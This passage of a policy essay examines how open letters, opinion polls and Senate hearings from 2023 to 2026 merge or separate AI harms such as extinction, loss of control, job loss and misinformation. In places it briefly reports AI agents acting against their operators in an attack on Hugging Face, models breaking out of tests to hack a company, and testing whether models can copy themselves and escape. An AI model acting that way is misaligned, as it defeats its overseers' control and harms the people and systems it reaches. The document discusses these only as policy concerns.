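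The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. Its central passage asks in four consecutive questions whether people should let machines flood their information channels "with propaganda and untruth", automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. The next sentence connects these questions by saying that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, but the passage does not claim that the harms have a common cause.

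The signatories mainly demanded that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. This demand fits the last two questions best. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explains that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Anyone using those systems to write propaganda or replace copywriters could have continued.

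Although the letter's title calls for a pause, further down it has a second list of demands, with separate remedies that fit the harms much better. These include watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic, audits and tracking of the most capable systems, and well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

**The extinction statement, May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach. The statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls for the world to make reducing the danger that AI wipes out humanity "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

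This text names one harm, extinction, and defines it by its severity without saying how it would happen. Extinction could follow from loss of control or from a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, and each would take different measures to prevent. The demand fits the harm only because it is so general. A government could declare extinction a global priority without doing anything in particular.

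The statement was deliberately narrow. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the preamble acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. According to the announcement reproduced in *Statement on AI Extinction*, the aim was to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss in politics without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, also said in the press release that the harms AI was already doing had to be addressed.

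The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such systems can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building them. The statement's context paragraph gives reasons that include "human economic obsolescence", losses of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks, and extinction.

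The demand covers these harms only if superintelligence causes them. A ban would not affect the decline in hiring of young programmers, because today's models are enough to cause it. The requirement for public support still gives the other harms some weight, because voters who feared for their jobs could refuse to lift the ban even if scientists thought the technology could be controlled.

Reporters could easily lose this distinction between future and present. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) replaced "economic obsolescence" with "mass unemployment" and described the ban as a pause. The new wording is simpler, and it makes the statement sound much more like a complaint about the current job market.

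The most recent text, "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), came from inside the industry. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. The newsletter writer thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 names. The letter describes one mechanism, in which companies may soon automate AI research and AI could then improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow development deliberately, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

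Here the reason matches the demand, and the text leaves out jobs and misinformation. But one phrase, about a possible need to buy time for "emerging risks", is vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, suspected that this phrase was "doing double duty". He argued that readers would think of models that break out of a test and hack a company, while many signatories meant machines that outcompete the human species. thezvi agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was the right choice.

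The table compares the four texts by the harms they mention and by what their signatories wanted.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-assisted cyberattack** | No | No | No, only "national security risks" | No, only "security measures" |
| **Job loss** | Yes | No | Yes, as economic obsolescence | No |
| **Misinformation and disinformation** | Yes | No | No | No |
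| **Loss of control** | Yes | Only as one route to extinction | Yes | Yes |
| **Main demand** | Six-month pause in training stronger models | Treat extinction as a global priority | Ban on superintelligence, with two conditions | Tools for slowing development |
| **Does the demand fit the harms?** | Loss of control, in part; the rest only through a second list | Yes, but it specifies no measure | Future harms only | Yes |

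Two of the four texts barely merge harms, and the four together show no steady trend towards merging between 2023 and 2026. None of the four names cyberattacks, and neither does the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Campaigners may have seen less need to raise a problem that police and security agencies already work on.

If lawmakers believed the two campaigns that do give a list, their likely mistake would be to neglect job loss and misinformation while thinking they had dealt with both.

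Other texts from the summer of 2026 show that neither pattern was inevitable. A group of economists confined their July statement to AI's effect on the economy. TagTeam's *We Must Act Now* reported over 200 signatories, including 15 Nobel laureates. The law firm CMS summarised the argument as a case for policies and institutions that steer AI towards complementing workers. By contrast, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws backed coordinated pacing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September. They warned that if researchers could not keep models from "going rogue", much of the country's digital infrastructure was at risk. They joined loss of control to cyberattack, but also explained how one would lead to the other.

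### Why campaigners join the harms

Campaigns list several harms together mainly to build a larger coalition. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* promoted a list of signatories that included both Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. People with such different politics are unlikely to fear the same harm most, and a list of harms lets each sign for their own reason. A broad coalition may not win votes in a legislature, however.

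A vague text can attract people who worry about different harms, just as a long list can. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reported that Hendrycks told the *New York Times* the extinction statement was short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. thezvi praised "Pacing the Frontier" on similar grounds, because people could sign it without endorsing a particular view of the dangers. With both methods, readers can learn little from a signature about which harm the signer wants the government to reduce.

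Some campaigners also think the harms share a cause. In September 2023 the activist Holly Elmore announced a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office over the company's release of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) argued that anyone with the weights could remove the safety measures. Someone could do this to run a scam or to build a weapon, so one remedy could plausibly reduce several harms.

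Elmore had called Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe", and people who shared her concern about extinction disagreed over whether this was wise. In the replies to the protest announcement, one defender said that ignoring the dangers of current models might provoke journalists to dismiss extinction as a distraction. An opponent saw nothing to gain by hiding behind moderate harms when many voters already seemed open to hearing about the extreme one. Opponents feared that lawmakers would respond with rules against the moderate harms but not the extreme one. Defenders replied that the public is not very sensitive to fine differences in messaging, which matter far more in drafting a law.

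Both sides in that exchange had a point, and they disagreed partly about timing. Joining harms in a slogan does little damage if somebody separates them again before the bill is written, which the defenders assumed would happen.

### Why critics want them kept apart

Other critics object to extinction talk itself. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender listed harms that AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They argued that companies were using "pseudoscientific research reports" to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They cited the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which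 they called toothless.

Hanna and Bender were right that voluntary promises do nothing for someone the police have wrongly arrested. But their example does not show that the White House would have acted on wrongful arrests if nobody had mentioned extinction. Their own list also merges distinct harms. Housing discrimination, deepfake pornography and wage theft have different perpetrators and come under different laws, and the article links them because they are happening now. Hanna and Bender reasonably complained that the ambiguity of the term "AI" makes clear discussion difficult, but their own case has the same problem.

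Their concern for present victims has held up better than their judgement that rogue AI was a fantasy. After the Hugging Face attack, regulators can no longer treat AI agents acting against their operators as purely hypothetical, though the attack does not make extinction likely.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, blamed the merging of harms on vocabulary more than company strategy. Everyone in AI policy can support "safety" and "responsibility", he wrote, so these words temporarily bring together people with incompatible views. He thought that people kept this agreement by staying silent about corporate power. At the policy conferences he attended, people would discuss laws to stop a future AI from controlling society but avoid discussing how AI companies might do so. His account explains well how harms could be merged without anybody intending it, but it rests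 on one sceptic's experience of meetings.

The argument about limited capacity is the most useful one for testing whether resources are misallocated. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that funders must choose. Making extinction a global priority therefore "necessarily implies" taking attention and money from other problems, among them AI's effect on workers and cybersecurity. They answered the objection that all the risks could be priorities by noting that human attention is finite too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a Google vice-president, so he had an interest in the outcome, but the argument does not depend on that.

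They also gave an example of conflicting remedies. Limits on the open release of models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but could make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. A legislator who treated "AI risk" as one quantity would miss this trade-off.

But "necessarily" is too strong. The argument assumes a fixed amount of attention, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s attention to AI risk seems to have been growing very quickly, judging by Shen's figures. Alarm about extinction could have brought in readers and politicians who then took an interest in fraud or jobs. Legislatures can't add time as easily as newspapers can add space, so the argument is more convincing for bills than for news coverage.

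Better evidence would not resolve some of the disagreement. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) described longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, so that reducing the chance of extinction outweighs improvements such as building a hospital. People who disagree about that idea could agree on every probability and still rank the harms differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) treated the whole dispute as a contest over power, resources and accountability. On that view, a campaign's choice of harms is evidence of both what its members fear and what they want.

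A more practical argument for separating the harms is that different groups have to address them. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* argued that governments should lead on bias, privacy and the exploitation of workers, because regulators already have rules and standards for such problems. It wanted governments and civil society groups to prepare together for job loss and disinformation, and private AI researchers to do the most to prevent loss of control, supported by public funding and regulation. Relying so heavily on private researchers looks too trusting after an incident that began inside a company's own tests. The article also warned that arguing over short-term and long-term risks could delay all regulation, which would leave both the victims Hanna and Bender describe and the future victims Soares warns about without protection.

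## Whether the public tells the harms apart

Adults mostly tell AI harms apart when pollsters ask about them one by one, and reading about extinction does not seem to make them care less about jobs or misinformation. The evidence gives little support to campaigners who list several harms in the hope that each fear will strengthen the others, or to critics who object to such lists because they expect the most dramatic fear to push the rest aside. Pollsters have learned much less about which harm people want the government to tackle first.

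### Three experiments on extinction headlines

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms was already common by June 2023, when the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* was one reply to it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the claim that concerns what readers think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

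In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

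Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on up to three scales:

- **Capability** was how likely they thought it that AI would cause a problem or be able to cause it.
- **Likelihood** was how probable they thought the outcome was within ten years.
- **Impact** was how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first study measured capability with a question that Hoes and Gilardi later realised might mix likelihood with impact. They asked about those separately in the second study and used all three scales in the third. The table shows how extinction headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

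| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability, extinction** | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| **Capability, present harms** | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Likelihood, present harms** | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
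| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| **Impact, present harms** | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing extinction, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on present harms were also increases, though only the first study's is clearly more than chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, whose p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Anyone who believes in distraction could reasonably cite it. But the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement rather than one picked at random, found a small rise. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 is very unlikely. Only the second study had British participants, so distraction among Britons remains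 possible.

Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together from person to person. Ratings of extinction and of present harms fell into separate groups, which suggests that people do not hold one general fear of AI. Participants thought present harms more likely than extinction but rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people are likely to think biased software matters as much as the end of humanity, so participants probably used the impact scale loosely. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, described people as much more worried about present risks, which fits the likelihood ratings better than the impact ratings.

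The experiments have other limits. Participants can give every harm a ten, so ratings may miss a trade-off that appears only when people have to choose. The participants came from an online panel and read a few headlines once, so their responses are weak evidence of how years of coverage affect people. Hoes and Gilardi also grouped bias, misinformation and job loss as "immediate risks", so they showed that people separate extinction from everyday harms but not that they separate job loss from misinformation. And they studied citizens, whose opinions are a poor guide to how legislators divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly counted the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but left its effect on funding and regulatory attention an open question.

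### One number for many policies

The most quoted polls concern AI as a whole. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Earlier that year, the results were similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71 per cent in May.

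The 64 per cent figure is therefore fairly reliable, but its meaning is unclear. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story, quoted a truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving lorries and a teacher angry that AI companies face no regulation. Both could answer that AI is developing too fast. Senator Sanders could cite the figure to support his data-centre moratorium, the Future of Life Institute to support its ban on superintelligence, and a trade union to support retraining schemes. Someone who opposed all three could reply that about a third of Americans think the pace is right or too slow. All of them would be quoting the poll accurately, because its question specifies neither a harm nor a remedy.

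Politicians and campaigners use such figures in this way. In September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) set that finding beside Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until the country has rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. Van Hollen wanted rules against "grave harm", which covers much more than the poll question did, though testing might well reduce the danger of extinction too.

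Even a question about extinction gives very different figures depending on its wording:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of adults concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, of whom about half were "very" concerned.
- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction because of AI was likely.

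The two findings are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely. But campaigners will prefer the first finding and sceptics the second.

Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. Given a choice between the ban and mandatory safety standards, only 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose standards. Supporters of a ban and supporters of standards can therefore each cite a large majority of the same voters. Across eight framings, between 59 and 78 per cent backed federal oversight, so support for some oversight looks solid even among people who would disagree about what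 kind.

Some survey questions combine several harms. One option in the AI Policy Institute's survey was to allow local data centres under a package of safety, security and transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining. It beat unregulated data centres by 73 per cent to 6. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) included a statement that AI threatens people's quality of life through "potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". On that question, the share of Americans who see AI as a risk has grown since 2020, but the answers don't show which of the three harms worried them.

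Broad agreement also tends to disappear when pollsters ask about practical arrangements. In December 2025 a Fox News poll found 8 in 10 voters in favour of developing AI carefully, but they split almost evenly between the industry (28 per cent), state governments (26) and Congress (24) on who should regulate it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll that supports both sides of the debate even better, in which 63 per cent of Americans said that products using AI made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI more.

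### Asking about each harm separately

People give much more varied answers when pollsters name the harms. The most detailed recent source is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed about 1,300 adults twice, in February and March and again in June and July. The researchers asked what impact people thought AI would have on each of 13 areas over the next ten years. They asked about different areas in the two waves and warned against reading all 13 as one ranking, but the six areas in the table all come from the summer wave. The table shows the percentage who expected a somewhat or very negative impact on each.

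| Area | All adults | Had not used AI in the past month | Used AI many times or daily | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal privacy and data security** | 69 | 68 | 69 | 72 | 64 |
| **Children's safety online** | 61 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 57 |
| **Employment and jobs** | 58 | 58 | 57 | 69 | 50 |
| **Accuracy of news and information online** | 51 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 43 |
| **Environment** | 48 | 54 | 46 | 67 | 35 |
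| **Education and skills** | 40 | 49 | 31 | 51 | 29 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 29 | 19 | 38 | 21 | 35 |

Privacy ranked first in every group. The gap between children's safety and jobs is small enough to be due to chance, but jobs clearly ranked above the accuracy of news. In the spring wave, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and only 16 per cent expected a negative one. Americans evidently do not judge everything about AI by one general mood.

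Some people seem to separate the harms more than others. The bottom row shows a gap of 38 points between the most and least common worries among frequent users, but only 19 among people who had not used AI. People may learn from experience where AI works well and where it does not. Adults under 30 also worry about most areas at fairly similar rates, with five of the six between 63 and 72 per cent. Each group has only about 200 to 500 members, so a difference of a few points means little, but the difference between 38 and 19 points is large.

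People worry less about themselves than about the country. In the spring, 29 per cent of respondents, or about four in ten of those who were working, feared that AI would cost them their own job or some of their hours. Polls on toxic waste showed a similar gap in the 1980s.

The Annenberg list has no item for loss of control and none specifically for cyberattacks. The Quinnipiac poll partly fills this gap by asking Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so quoting that figure as evidence of fear of rogue AI overstates that fear.

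### Whether the worries move together

If people had one general worry about AI, bad news about one harm should increase their worry about the others. The evidence is mixed, but more of it suggests that worry about each harm changes separately.

Between the two Annenberg waves, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. Most respondents took part in both waves, and their individual answers show the same pattern. This specific grievance grew quickly without a matching decline in opinion of AI in general, although data centres are not one of the four harms.

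Quinnipiac's polls provide a second test. In September, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company heads came between the two polls, so that share should have risen if alarm about rogue agents had spread to everyday harms. Worry about work had grown earlier, with the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rising from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

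Liberals and conservatives also respond differently to the same news. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern about extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44. Conservatives saw many of the same events, so coverage alone does not explain the rise well.

The best evidence for the merging hypothesis comes from Gallup (2026), whose survey with Bentley University found that Americans had become less positive about AI this year. Young adults became more sceptical about several things at once, including AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. Together with the narrow spread of young people's answers in the Annenberg survey, this suggests that the hypothesis describes adults under 30 better than older adults. But business use and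 jobs are closely related, so it's not surprising that opinions of them moved together.

### Which harm should come first

None of these pollsters appears to have asked which AI harm the government should tackle first. AP-NORC came closest by asking how important each of several goals should be to the government. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave protecting workers that rating. Most people gave the same rating to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth, about half gave it to innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competition with China.

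Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the two leading goals scored equally. A legislator with money for only one could not tell from this poll which to choose. The AI Policy Institute's finding that 84 per cent of voters want Congress to address loss of control has the same weakness. It also came from asking voters only to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that usually inflates agreement.

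RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which people had to choose their biggest concern. Twenty-nine per cent chose higher electricity costs, 24 per cent chose blackouts and 21 per cent chose job loss. The poll also included questions about data centres, which may have made people think of electricity. Still, the top two answers are not among the four harms that campaign texts usually mention.

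People can also worry about a harm without wanting politicians to spend time on it. In the survey that Jain reported, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25 per cent of all voters, left AI out. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) attributed some of this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and being unable to connect extinction with their own lives. They argued that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. A senator who ignored the subject would so far have had little to fear from voters, which weakens the idea that public alarm is forcing lawmakers to act.

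### Distraction outside the opinion polls

The distraction claim is also about what companies, funders and politicians do. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the claim into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards future risks, and politicians writing laws about future AI. For each, they considered whether the effect existed, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

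They concluded that the claim was largely unsupported. On lawmaking, they pointed out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bill that reaches a governor has already taken up committee time, staff work and floor votes, which is the distraction critics have in mind. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. He and his co-authors conceded that some distraction is possible, because a measure such as cleaning biased training data might do little to prevent extinction.

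Swoboda and colleagues relied on a 2023 analysis of public indicators before and after that spring, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. Google searches for most researchers and organisations working on present harms held steady or increased. Prominent critics of extinction talk gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. In a statistical model of the search data, interest in extinction mostly had no detectable effect on interest in present harms, and the clearest negative effect was on interest in copyright.

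Each indicator is weak. ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so interest in present harms could have grown, but by less than interest in extinction. The search model works only if no unmeasured event affected interest in both subjects, which is unlikely. Foundations also often take more than a few months to change their plans. One indicator supported the opposite conclusion. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The analysis is good evidence against the crudest version of the claim, in which critics of present harms lost their audience and their funding, but not against subtler versions.

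Some people who fear extinction go further and argue that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. They point out that learning about a new danger of a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller, and that most measures against one harm help with the others or at least do not get in the way. The first of Hoes and Gilardi's studies fits this argument, but the later two did not confirm it, and the polls suggest that worry about one harm often grows alone. It is safer to conclude only that fears of AI seldom weaken each other.

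Alliances between campaigners are a separate matter. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan acknowledged that he had been wrong to accept the distraction argument. He thought that people worried about safety and people worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's 2023 order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. But some campaigners on extinction risk complain that Washington politicians came to dislike the word "safety" because they associated it with campaigns about bias. If they are right, concern about bias made it harder to get a hearing for extinction risk.

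### Scarce time in a legislature

The best reply to this evidence is that citizens and legislators face different limits. A survey respondent can raise every rating at once, but a committee that spends a morning on rogue AI cannot spend the same morning on unemployment insurance. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments therefore do little to weaken Richards and colleagues' argument about limited capacity.

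Some legislators share the worry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee did not rule out catastrophe and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for it. Its members expressed a concern about their own profession, but they did not show that any law on disinformation had failed for lack of time.

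Voters' low interest in AI could further limit the legislative time given to it. If only 6 per cent of them put it among their top two issues, party leaders have little reason to give it more days, and time spent on one harm leaves less for the others. But a hearing on extinction may instead take time from transport or farming, in which case people harmed by today's AI lose nothing. Extinction's share of the AI debate could grow in either case, so a better measure is whether legislators spent fewer hours on job loss, fraud and misinformation after extinction entered the debate than before.

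## What hearings and state committees discussed

The evidence on how legislators divided their time comes from individual hearings and two studies of what legislators discussed. No count of AI hearings by subject has turned up for 2023 to 2026, though one may exist. Senators often listed unlike harms together when they talked about AI in general, but the committee system then tended to separate them. Loss of control got little attention before 2026.

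### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee spent almost three hours questioning Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI systems. The committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the transcript of the hearing.

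Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened the hearing by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice. He then listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

Thirteen senators asked questions. The table lists them in the order they spoke and compares their concerns with Altman's main proposal, a licence for models above a certain level of capability.

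| Senator | Main concerns in the first round | Would Altman's licence have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Blumenthal** | Wrong answers, for example on drug interactions; job loss | Not with jobs; with wrong answers, only from future models |
| **Hawley** | Manipulation of voters; use of personal data to hold people's attention | Only with future models |
| **Durbin** | Repeating the mistake of shielding social media companies from lawsuits | No, this needs liability law |
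| **Blackburn** | Privacy; use of musicians' work without payment | No, this needs privacy and copyright law |
| **Klobuchar** | False polling information; loss of income for local news | No, ChatGPT could already invent a polling place |
| **Graham** | No right to sue and no licensing; drones that choose targets | In part |
| **Coons** | False information, elections, Chinese influence on AI's values | Only with future models |
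| **Kennedy** | People using AI to "kill all of us", on purpose or not | Yes, the best fit |
| **Hirono** | Fake images and election fraud | No, as Altman told her |
| **Padilla** | Bias; poor service in languages other than English | No |
| **Ossoff** | Police acting on AI predictions; privacy; children | No |
| **Booker** | Control of AI by a few companies | No, and it could make this worse |
| **Welch** | Disinformation above all, then privacy, bias and jobs | Only with future models |

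False or manipulative political content came up most often, and Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Hirono and Welch all raised it. No senator asked about cyberattacks, but Marcus mentioned them when he warned about Auto-GPT, a program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. He said an outside agency should check such products for security risks before release. Late in the hearing he remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate, but wanted time for later ones too. The pause letter had been public for almost two months by then, and it clearly had not displaced discussion of present harms at the hearing. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) summarised the senators' worries as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security.

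Blumenthal merged two harms. He quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by discussing jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, and Blumenthal did not ask him to name one. Later that month Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The senators missed a chance to ask how extinction might happen, partly because Blumenthal, the chair, took the warning to be about unemployment.

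### What the proposed agency was for

Altman, Marcus and several senators wanted a new agency, but they had different harms in mind:

- **Altman** wanted it to license the most capable models and test whether they could copy themselves and escape. He suggested the ability to manipulate people or to help create new biological agents as possible triggers for a licence.
- **Marcus** wanted a safety review before any company released a product to 100 million people, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and a power to recall products afterwards. This would have covered bad medical advice from existing chatbots.
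- **Graham** compared AI to nuclear power plants and wanted an agency that could take a company's licence away.
- **Welch** wanted a commission for both social media and AI, to protect privacy and intellectual property and to act against bias and disinformation.

Hirono asked about a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, and Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images. She replied that this did not require a whole licensing scheme. Altman agreed and said he wanted licences for systems much more powerful than those of 2023. Most of the harms senators had raised that morning were therefore outside his proposal. None of the four versions of the agency would have done much for people who lost their jobs, a problem Altman said would mostly require government action.

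Montgomery kept the harms apart more consistently than anyone else. She asked for "different rules for different risks", applied to particular uses of AI, and did not think a new agency was necessary. Her employer, IBM, had an obvious interest in avoiding a licence. Hirono fairly objected that one general tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator would struggle to classify it by use.

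Near the end, Hawley read out a list of harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked whether the pause letter's signatories were right. Marcus had signed it, but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". Booker said nobody was going to pause, and Blumenthal warned that rival countries would continue. Hawley preferred to let people sue AI companies. That could help a patient who acted on false medical advice, but an employee whose firm lawfully replaced her with software would have no obvious claim.

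Support for an agency is the best evidence of merging in the transcript, because it made people who feared different things appear to agree. Blumenthal, however, said that Congress could create ten agencies and companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

Sen. Blumenthal was still pursuing the idea at a July 2023 hearing on principles for regulation. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here*, a law firm's account, reports that he opened with the need to address public "fear" and wanted an agency to develop countermeasures against autonomous AI systems. According to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he meant the hearing to lead to "real laws, enforceable laws". This is some evidence for the third link in the merging argument, in which lawmakers respond to a general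 worry. But the harm he had in mind was more specific in July than in May, which the argument does not predict.

### Leach's study of six hearings

Both hearings belonged to a series of six on the "Oversight of AI", which the same subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read or watched all 15 hours of testimony and sorted passages of up to six lines into recurring themes. Three stood out:

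- **Great benefits.** Altman said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer. Blumenthal later spoke of curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argued that senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications in this way.
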